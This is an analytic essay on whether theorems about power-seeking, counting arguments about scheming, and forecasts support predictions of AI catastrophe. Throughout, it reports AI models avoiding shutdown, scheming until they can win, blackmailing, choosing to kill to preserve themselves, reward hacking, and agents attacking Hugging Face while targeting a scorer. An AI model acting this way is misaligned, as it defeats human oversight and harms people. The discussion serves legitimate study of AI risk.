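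Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

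The general theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes that such an agent could reach. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. No state in either set may appear in any other long-run outcome that could be best for some reward function. If both conditions hold, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

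Impatience can weaken the effect. If the agent at the fork cared only about its very next state, it would compare Off with the hall, and the rearrangements would split evenly between them. Turner and colleagues prove a version of the result for every level of patience, but that version requires the routes to match as well as the destinations, and they acknowledge that few environments are so symmetrical.

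People worry in particular that agents will avoid shutdown. An agent that has shut down can't reach any other state, so if several other lasting states are available, most rearrangements of the rewards make it best to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues use the video game *Pac-Man* as an example. Most ways of assigning rewards, even ones unrelated to the game's usual score, would make it best to avoid dying immediately, because a living player can reach many more states.

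The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, but real systems don't. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but haven't proved it. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

Thorstad shows that a designer could easily reverse the count by replacing Off with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. The agent might count white sheep in one state and black sheep in another. If Dreamland has ten states, the highest reward falls there in 10 of every 13 cases, so most rearrangements now favour going left.

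Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If real agents would enter Dreamland, engineers can solve the shutdown problem by building one. If real agents would see that all its states are much the same, counting states is a bad way to predict what they will do.

An agent that wanted to make paperclips would surely not care whether a sheep was white or black, so the second possibility is more plausible. This is a serious problem for using the theorem to make predictions, because the answer depends on how someone chose to divide up the states. It is less of a problem for Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument, since the paperclip maker would avoid both Dreamland and Off because neither contains any paperclips.

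### Choosing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that the desires of a superintelligence called Sia are drawn at random from all possible desires. He uses decision theory to find out which of Sia's choices we could predict.

In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. Gallow lets Sia care about its actions as well as their results. For example, a Sia that loves calculating π might not want to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. When there are three options, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each, so nobody could be more than 50% sure which one Sia would choose.

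Sequences of choices are more predictable. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, but the game ends as soon as it takes one. If its desires are random, there is a 10% chance that it likes the first day's prize best, so there is a 90% chance that it will wait. Turner and colleagues found the same preference for keeping options open.

But an agent can prefer having more choices later without preferring to survive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to nine rounds. Sia therefore has ten possible plans: take the safe option in one particular round, or never take it. Nine of the ten begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it will probably risk its life in the first round.

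Gallow finds better support for the claim that agents preserve their desires. Suppose that Sia can keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will certainly make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one possible outcome, while keeping them lets it choose the better of two. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be the best, it keeps its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Both claims could be true, since an agent may usually have a reason to keep its goals without being irrational if it gives them up.

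Gallow finds no similar bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list (survival, self-improvement, technology and resources) and concludes that the instrumental convergence claim is mostly false. He also criticises Bostrom's inference from what would be useful to what agents will pursue, although his own results don't depend on that criticism. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much of his time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to accumulate resources first. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, acquiring a large fortune might make a milk delivery more certain than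 doing nothing would, but slower than going straight to the shop.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources much more easily than we can. Gallow answers that what counts as a drawback of acquiring them depends on what the agent wants, which nobody knows. He is right that we can't assume Sia would dislike the same things as people. But delay and the risk of failure are drawbacks for almost any goal that depends on results, and a more capable agent can usually reduce both. So greater ability probably makes agents with such goals more likely to pursue resources, though this isn't true of every agent that Gallow's random draw could produce.

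### When power is predictably attractive

Tarsney thinks Bostrom's claim contains an important truth. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility and that their goals are random. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

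Survival fits this definition if a living agent could always do nothing and get the same results as if it were dead. Tarsney treats this as a mild idealisation, but Gallow would not accept it, because his hypothetical agent, Sia, may care whether it is dead or idle. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that cares only about something outside itself, such as the number of paperclips, but much less so for an agent with preferences about its own conduct.

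Most real choices are harder to rank, because each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents will choose. In his example with four outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two agents that value a satisfactory outcome at 1 and any other at 0.

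| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by three of the four outcomes | 1 | 0.83 |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to protect itself against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to improve its chances of getting the one good outcome. We therefore have to know something about an agent's goals to predict which position it will choose.

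Not knowing the agent's goals mostly stops being a problem if the agent could get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every agent would want such power, but whether it would try to get it depends on the risk and on what it already has. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and gives the agent its best outcome, worth 1, while failure gives it the worst, worth 0. If the agent can expect v without trying, it should try only if p is greater than v. An agent that can already expect 0.9 therefore needs more than a 90% chance of success, while a 20% chance is enough for one that can expect only 0.1.

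Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts a lot about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but much less about an AI in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get close to that. He also observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Agents with more than one goal

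Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but doubts that this tells us much about what agents will do. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AIs would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

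*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that scenarios based on convergence treat an intelligent agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal. It argues that having many values helps an intelligent system cope with an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them.

Having many goals is not enough to make an agent safe, though, because each goal gives it another use for resources. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because his scruples restrict how he pursues his other goals, and an AI would need goals that do the same.

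He thinks today's language models give some reason for optimism. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that the model understood what a person giving such an instruction would want, but weaker evidence about what an AI will do during a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on more advanced models, and at least one recognised that the activity was malicious, but hundreds of others took part.

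### Keeping options open and removing humans

An agent that avoids shutdown may still leave people alone. In the decision tree, most assignments of rewards favour going right, but the agent may then spend its time peacefully in the garden. Thorstad argues that the shutdown results belong at a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. They help explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would also have a reason to avoid shutdown.

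Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They call this an extrapolation and acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power, as they define it, disempowers anyone else. Power in this sense need not be scarce, and agents compete for it only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's.

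An AI that wants different things from people can still have a reason to leave them alive, which is to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it would remove options. Similarly, an AI that controlled the world could kill people later if it wanted to, but might be unable to bring them back once they were dead. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, because other thinking agents keep forcing it to make decisions. Trying to exterminate people could also leave much to chance, since the result would depend on how they responded.

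These considerations could be outweighed if living people threatened the AI's control. But they still make instrumental convergence a better reason to predict that an AI would take control than that it would kill everyone.

But an agent keeps its options open so that it can eventually use them. Once it is secure, it will bring about the final state it likes best, and its earlier reasons for keeping people alive may no longer apply. The forecast of extinction therefore depends much more on which goals training is likely to produce than on any theorem about power.

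### Which goals does training make likely?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* sets out the general form of arguments that predict an AI's goals by counting the possibilities: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In the argument for catastrophe, the Xs are the many possible goals that are incompatible with human survival, and the Ys are the few that are compatible with it. The argument allows that training might select strongly for the Ys, so the dispute is about whether it does.

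*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Belrose and Pope, disputes a version of the counting argument used in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. The report concerns schemers, AIs that pretend to share their developers' goals while planning to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any final goal, since almost any goal would give it a reason to behave well until training was over. An AI that isn't scheming must have benign motives, and far fewer goals meet that requirement. According to the argument, training is therefore likely to produce a schemer, because there are more possible schemers.

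Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs could label 20 new ones in 2^20, or just over a million, ways. Only one is completely right, and nearly all the others get about half the labels wrong. If every labelling that fits the training data were equally likely, the network would do no better on new photographs than tossing a coin. Real networks do far better because training strongly favours some labellings over others.

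Carlsmith welcomed the challenge and said more debate of this kind could lead to fast progress, although he expected experiments to be more informative. He put more weight on what he called a hazy counting argument, which does not depend on all goals being equally likely. According to this argument, many kinds of schemer would do well in training, and since nobody has a good account of which motives training selects, we should take seriously the chance of getting a schemer.

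Some readers thought even the hazy version was only weak evidence, since an equally hazy argument would have predicted that networks could only memorise their training data. Others answered that networks did tend to memorise, and that engineers had to find ways to prevent it. Engineers could check whether they had succeeded by testing a network on new photographs. A schemer would try to pass the equivalent test, so engineers may find it much harder to tell whether they have prevented scheming.

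Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals is not enough without a probability measure, which assigns a weight to each goal. Turner and colleagues note that their own use of "most" weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, and that in practice some may be much more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards.

Weighting the possible goals differently can greatly change the probability that an agent has a particular one. Suppose that 1,000 goals fit the training data equally well and the developers intended only one of them. If all the goals have equal weight, the chance of getting the intended one is one in a thousand. Now suppose that training favours goals with short descriptions, so that each extra bit of length halves a goal's weight, and that the other 999 goals are all the same length. If the intended goal is 12 bits shorter than the others, it has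 4,096 times the weight of each, and its chance rises to about 80%. If it is five bits longer, because human values are complicated, its chance falls to about one in 32,000.

Thorstad illustrates the same point with a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he gives these options would make him a criminal. But the number of crimes available doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign those values at random. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to have enough capacity for moral learning, and good enough training data, to learn good values too.

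That is a good reply to an argument based only on counting, but it relies on our long experience of how people turn out, and we have no such experience of superintelligences. The orthogonality thesis also implies that an agent can understand morality without being motivated by it, and training may teach the understanding more reliably than the motivation.

Researchers can collect better evidence by training many networks with different data and random starting points, then seeing which goals each one pursues in unfamiliar situations. The keys and chests experiment was a simple test of this kind. Enough of these tests would show how often each goal arises in networks that researchers can safely study. To apply those frequencies to a superintelligence, a predictor would have to assume that the same training still tends to produce the same goals when the agent is much more capable and has opportunities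 that no test could safely offer.

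## Should a theory that predicts the end also predict the events before it?

An amateur can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting its moves, but this doesn't tell us whether anyone could have predicted how programmers would come to build Stockfish. Yudkowsky's critics want him to say more about the equivalent process for AI, the development path by which people build and improve AI systems until one of them is a superintelligence. A superintelligence's moves may be unpredictable because it is smarter than we are. That reason doesn't apply to most of the development path, because people are doing the building and none of the systems so far is a superintelligence.

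The argument for catastrophe also includes a claim about earlier events. Its third premise is that training with methods like today's gives an AI goals its developers didn't intend. Companies train new models every few months, so anyone who believes this premise should be able to say what it implies about those models.

### The charge

Matthew Barnett made this criticism in 2024, in comments on a statement by MIRI. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at less than 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% unless the world paused AI development. He argued that a model good enough to justify that much confidence should also produce new predictions about events before the catastrophe, so that other people could check it. He knew of no major prediction from MIRI in twenty years that events had confirmed. Yudkowsky's answer was that endpoints are easier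 to predict than intermediate points. Barnett considered this "a cop-out" and thought the reverse was usually true in forecasting.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) developed the charge. They think a prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as that evidence. They call a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly, and then maintained that their views had been compatible with these developments all along.

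The three of them founded Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, and they begin their essay by noting that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the argument for catastrophe being wrong, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't refute them.

### Climate, asteroids and a single atom

One of the first replies to Barnett in 2024 was that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that this compares two kinds of quantity, an average and a single value, rather than a near date and a far one. Weather itself is harder to predict ten days ahead than three days ahead.

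Another reader pointed out that a climate forecast for 2100 almost always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would be suspicious without them. A model predicts three degrees of warming by adding up the warming in the years before 2100. The same reader said that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky people will see it before then, though not what colour it will be.

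The asteroid example helps specify what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory should be expected to predict. A theory of orbits has to predict positions but not colours. Likewise, a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about the goals of trained models, but it doesn't have to predict which company will be ahead in 2027 or what its shares will be worth.

Other examples favour Yudkowsky. One of his defenders mentioned a projection that the Gulf Stream will collapse before 2095, with 2050 as the middle estimate. On those figures, one could be more than 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100, but only about 60% sure that it will still be flowing in 2040. The same defender described a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. The atom has a 50% chance of surviving for a minute, but its chance of surviving for an hour is 1/2^60, or about one in 10^18. So when an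 event is nearly certain but its timing is uncertain, the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future.

Barnett had accepted the example of chemical reactions, but said chemists have strong evidence and a well-tested theory. Physicists have both for the atom too. They have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay, and their theory also gives a probability of decay for every earlier minute, which anyone can check with a large sample. For Stockfish, the evidence is thousands of finished games.

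A theory can therefore be trustworthy about an ending without predicting the events before it, if other processes of the same kind have already ended. But nobody has seen a civilisation build a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from partly similar cases, such as human evolution, or from earlier stages of AI development. Barnett was right to ask for predictions about earlier events in this case, though he was wrong to suggest that it is strange in general to predict an endpoint more confidently than the steps towards it.

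### Rivals who expect the same near future

In another online discussion, a defender of the pessimists compared the dispute to an argument about a dog sitting in a burning room. If one person predicts that the fire will spread and kill the dog, and another expects the fire to go out, they can find out who is wrong by watching the fire. But if the second person also expects the fire to spread and thinks the dog will somehow survive, the two will agree about everything until the end. The defender said the pessimists have made many predictions that most people would have rejected, such as that machines would match human intelligence within our lifetimes and would act as agents and not just tools. On this view, the pessimists have nothing left to test only when their opponents agree with these predictions, and then neither side does.

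Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows why this works in both directions:

odds after an observation = odds before × P(observation | first theory) / P(observation | second theory)

If both theories make the observation equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The observation is then no more evidence for the optimist's theory than for the pessimist's.

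The symmetry is real, but it is less useful to someone who is very confident. Moving from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 90% (odds of 9 to 1) takes evidence that is 36 times likelier if the pessimists are right than if they are wrong. If everything so far was equally likely on both theories, all of that evidence has to come from the arguments.

A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says that if a future system logically implies certain risks, it is silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence for them. A valid argument needs no experiment to support its reasoning, but its conclusion is only as certain as its premises, and premises about what training does to a neural network do need experiments.

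### An AI that waits until it can win

Yudkowsky also gave a more specific explanation for the lack of early signs, in a long debate about how AI would develop (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, takes the danger seriously but expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would not act against them, because it wouldn't want to get caught. An AI that was very certain of hiding everything would act, and it might come only hours later, so people should not count on seeing small attempts before a big one. He expected a weaker AI to learn to avoid whatever its operators would recognise as bad, and the operators to be pleased with it.

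S.K., in a line-by-line reply to the Mechanize essay, similarly argues that today's models would gain nothing by trying to take over the world, because none of them could do it or survive without people.

Barnett and colleagues think this kind of reasoning could make anyone look guilty. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone. Most people would reject the second explanation unless they had specific evidence for it, and Barnett and colleagues think the same standard should apply to AIs that seem friendly.

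The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have been sharing food for a very long time, and nearly all of them could have poisoned it but didn't. No AI has yet had a real opportunity to take over, so the good record of AIs comes only from situations in which a takeover would have failed.

But if Yudkowsky is right that AIs with bad goals behave well until they can win, then both sides expect good behaviour, and years of it won't help settle the question. Researchers can try to get round this by making a model believe it has an opportunity to win. The test is informative only if the model is convinced, and S.K. thinks the leading models can probably tell when people are testing them.

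### What the incidents show

AIs have not always behaved well, though. Barnett and colleagues list the six kinds of incident that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in their book's online supplement:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-spreading programs.
- Several companies' models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
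- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if training gives AIs "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues say it is the opposite of what one would expect from alien drives, because every item is something people do, and Hitler was a person. They also emphasise that such behaviour is rare. S.K. replies that one badly written instruction was enough to make Grok play MechaHitler, which would happen to almost no human, and that an earlier ChatGPT model developed an obsession with spirals that nobody has explained. S.K. adds that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, since people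 who have them have committed genocide.

Neither side said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour would count as alien and which as human, so each can fit almost any incident to its own label. It is more useful to ask whether the developers wanted the behaviour. In these cases they plainly did not, which gives some support to the claim that training produces things nobody intended. But Barnett and colleagues observe that developers found such problems after release and fixed many of them, and that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The argument for catastrophe also depends on the unintended goals remaining uncorrected, and the incidents of 2025 don't support that part.

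Another possible objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence unfairly. They say a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly, but they treat its misbehaviour as confirmation of their theory. Giving misbehaviour more weight can be legitimate. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of behaving well for a month if their theory is right, and a 99% chance if a rival theory is. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely would lower the probability of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to 49% after a good month but raise it to 83% after a bad one. Fifty good months in a row would lower it to 11% if each month were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because the same training produces the friendly behaviour every time, but it would be inconsistent to give them no weight.

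Pessimists' warnings about reward hacking, in which an AI games its scoring rule, also do not prove much. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum cites a 1998 experiment, from before MIRI existed, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. Programmers had known about the problem for years, so predicting it took no special insight into superintelligence.

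Both sides could explain the attack on Hugging Face equally easily. The agents took an interest in the scorer, which looks like reward hacking, one of the risks that Barnett and colleagues consider plausible. They also persisted towards an unintended result, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Neither side forecast what agents in that position would do, so it is hard to give either one credit.

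### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano had tried to get such forecasts in 2021 by offering to bet with Yudkowsky on any question about AI, science or technology, but they struggled to find one. Yudkowsky said that he expected business as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, and that Christiano expected smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. In the short run, both would extend the same trend lines. Christiano replied that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later claim those years as evidence for his view.

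They eventually disagreed about whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano first gave it less than 4%, then looked at past problems and medal thresholds and raised this to 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out what each result would mean. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn

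log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit

of credit, so an observer who had trusted them equally could give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. If no AI won, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano later warned against taking the weights too seriously, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

Google's and OpenAI's systems reached that standard in July 2025, but according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered and had the organisers certify its result, while OpenAI evaluated its own model. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed that the answer was yes.

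So Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought gold was unlikely. Christiano had said in advance that this result would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt transition to powerful AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He also said it would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. This support is awkward for Yudkowsky, because he also confidently predicts how the future ends.

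The result also revealed less about AI than either of them might have expected. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both systems solved the same five of the six problems. On a difficulty scale used by the American team's coach, those five were rated between 5 and 25, and a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May. The sixth was rated 50, and no system solved it. Epoch AI concludes that the models had become more reliable but had not clearly gained a new ability. The bet was about mathematics, so it could not have tested any theory about what AIs will want.

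### Grading AI 2027

The most detailed predictions by people who expect AI to be extremely dangerous are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander helped write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the scenario's first year. The method is to write down a concrete story, later check whether events are following it, and then adjust the remaining dates according to how fast events are moving.

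| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project estimates that the quantities it forecast changed at about 65% of the predicted pace on average, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. Weighting all fifteen numerical predictions equally gives 75%, but the group preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen were about computing power.

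In the scenario, AI went from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, that would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group's model allows for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, and gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

One of the worst scores was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to the group lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The grader added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

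These are real predictions, and the AI Futures Project published its misses along with its hits, so some people who worry about catastrophe do make claims that can fail. But other forecasters made similar mistakes about the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey run by the AI Digest. The AI Futures Project reports that the survey's respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the true figure was 81%. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Someone could do about as well as *AI 2027* on these measures by following trends, without any view on whether AI will kill people.

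One of the scenario's endings depends on what AIs want, but none of its numbers are about that. The closest thing to a test in the first year was a prediction that AIs in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project counts MechaHitler as a possible failure of this prediction, but isn't sure how much of it users had provoked. If the prediction did fail, it was too optimistic about how AIs would behave.

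### Where the forecasts differ

Yudkowsky suggested events that he thought were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, or anyone to spend that much on one model before people had faced the danger from AI, so they couldn't bet on these events. The remaining disagreements are harder to turn into bets, but some observations would still favour one side.

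| Possible observation | Who expects it | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The world economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
| A model's training data and objective reliably predict what it will do in new situations | Barnett and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| AIs that can resist control only in some circumstances reveal problems that people can then fix | Barnett and colleagues | Yudkowsky |
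| Methods that make weaker AIs safe still work on an AI that could defeat humanity | Barnett and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |

For world output to double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on its usual trend until the world ends abruptly, so such a boom would be strong evidence against his account of how AI will develop. Christiano expects the boom and still worries about what comes after it, so it would not show that AI was safe. Ordinary growth would be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's account, because people who think AI is overrated expect that too.

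The second row is the easiest to test now. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution could shape people's motives only through their genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks it is wrong to lend money at interest. The child will almost certainly come to think so too. S.K. objects that people brought up to condemn sex outside marriage have often had it anyway. Both sides could write down what they expect a new model to do in unfamiliar situations, then compare their predictions with what it does. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as a surprise to avoid repeating their dispute over MechaHitler.

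As for the third row, the agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages behind and did not wait until they were sure to escape notice. This is evidence that some AIs will reveal dangerous tendencies early. But those agents were trying to pass a test, and Yudkowsky's prediction is about an AI that understands what its operators would do if they caught it.

The last row concerns what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after, so nobody can test it safely in advance.

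## How confident can anyone be about minds more capable than their own?

Nobody can safely build a superintelligence to find out whether it would kill everyone, so anyone who gives a probability for that outcome has to rely on arguments. Some people think the arguments justify near certainty. Others think a less capable mind can't know anything useful about a more capable one, which would make every such probability worthless.

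### The exchange of 1998

Vinge's "opaque wall" is the classic statement of the view that people cannot predict minds more capable than their own. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind profoundly different from ours. He asked whether a sped-up dog's mind would gain any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. If not, people might think about a strongly superhuman mind for a thousand years and still not understand it.

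In 1998 Robin Hanson tried to have this idea examined more critically. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open email discussion ran for two weeks.

Bostrom thought that progress might become extremely fast and that superintelligence might arrive, but he rejected the claim that nobody could predict what came next. He predicted, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he argued, forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. People could also influence the values of the first superintelligence, because they would build it. A forecaster could therefore list the values its most influential builders might hold,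 and expect the world to settle into whatever state best satisfied one of those values.

The forecast about values was the most ambitious and is now the most doubtful. Bostrom said it assumed that the builders made no serious mistake, and people who predict catastrophe expect them to make one. He also admitted that knowing a superintelligence's values might not be enough to predict the result. For example, someone who knew that it wanted as much pleasure as possible would still not know which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

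Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, while people can reason abstractly about minds in general, including minds better than their own. He expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, and saw no reason to expect a point beyond which we could predict nothing. He also questioned on economic grounds how fast things would change. He argued that faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Computers had made engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up the improvement of computer chips, because the design work kept getting harder.

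Predictions based on physics are firmer. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford pointed out that superhuman minds would not travel faster than light and would still have to protect their power supplies.

In an email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney answered the claim that people would be like insects to more capable minds by pointing out that insects predict people quite well at the level of detail their instincts deal with. A butterfly flies away from any large animal, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. Finney suggested that reasoning from natural selection might give us similarly crude but useful predictions about posthumans. If many minds compete and copy themselves, those that gather more resources and make more copies will become more common, whatever else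 they want. The argument requires a population of competitors, though, and Bostrom suspected there might not be one.

The insect comparison also shows how such predictions fail. Fleeing from large animals does not protect a butterfly from insecticide or from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Its instincts work when people behave like the animals its ancestors met, and a superintelligence could do many things that no earlier threat has done.

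Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He now claimed only that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the milder wording hard to object to. Nine days later he gave up on the debate, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come.

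The milder claim is easier to defend, and it allows predictions like Bostrom's and Benford's. But those predictions rule out very little that people care about. For example, the speed of light limits how soon a superintelligence could reach another star, but it has no bearing on whether anyone on Earth would still be alive.

### Predicting discoveries

Another argument for pessimism about prediction, which doesn't involve superior minds, comes from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict that growth, and he concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

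In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch says that someone forecasting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could be a source of energy. Predicting the discovery in full would have meant making it. Even a forecaster who knew that nuclear power was coming would have wrongly concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they would not have foreseen an environmental movement that opposed it.

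Popper's argument is close to Vinge's principle, with a future discovery in place of a smarter agent's move. It has the same limit, because people who can't state a discovery in advance may still be able to make a rougher forecast. A publisher who doesn't know the plot of a successful novelist's next book can still be confident that it will sell well. Popper's conclusion holds for the parts of history that depend on which discoveries people make, but not for outcomes that would be much the same whatever they discover.

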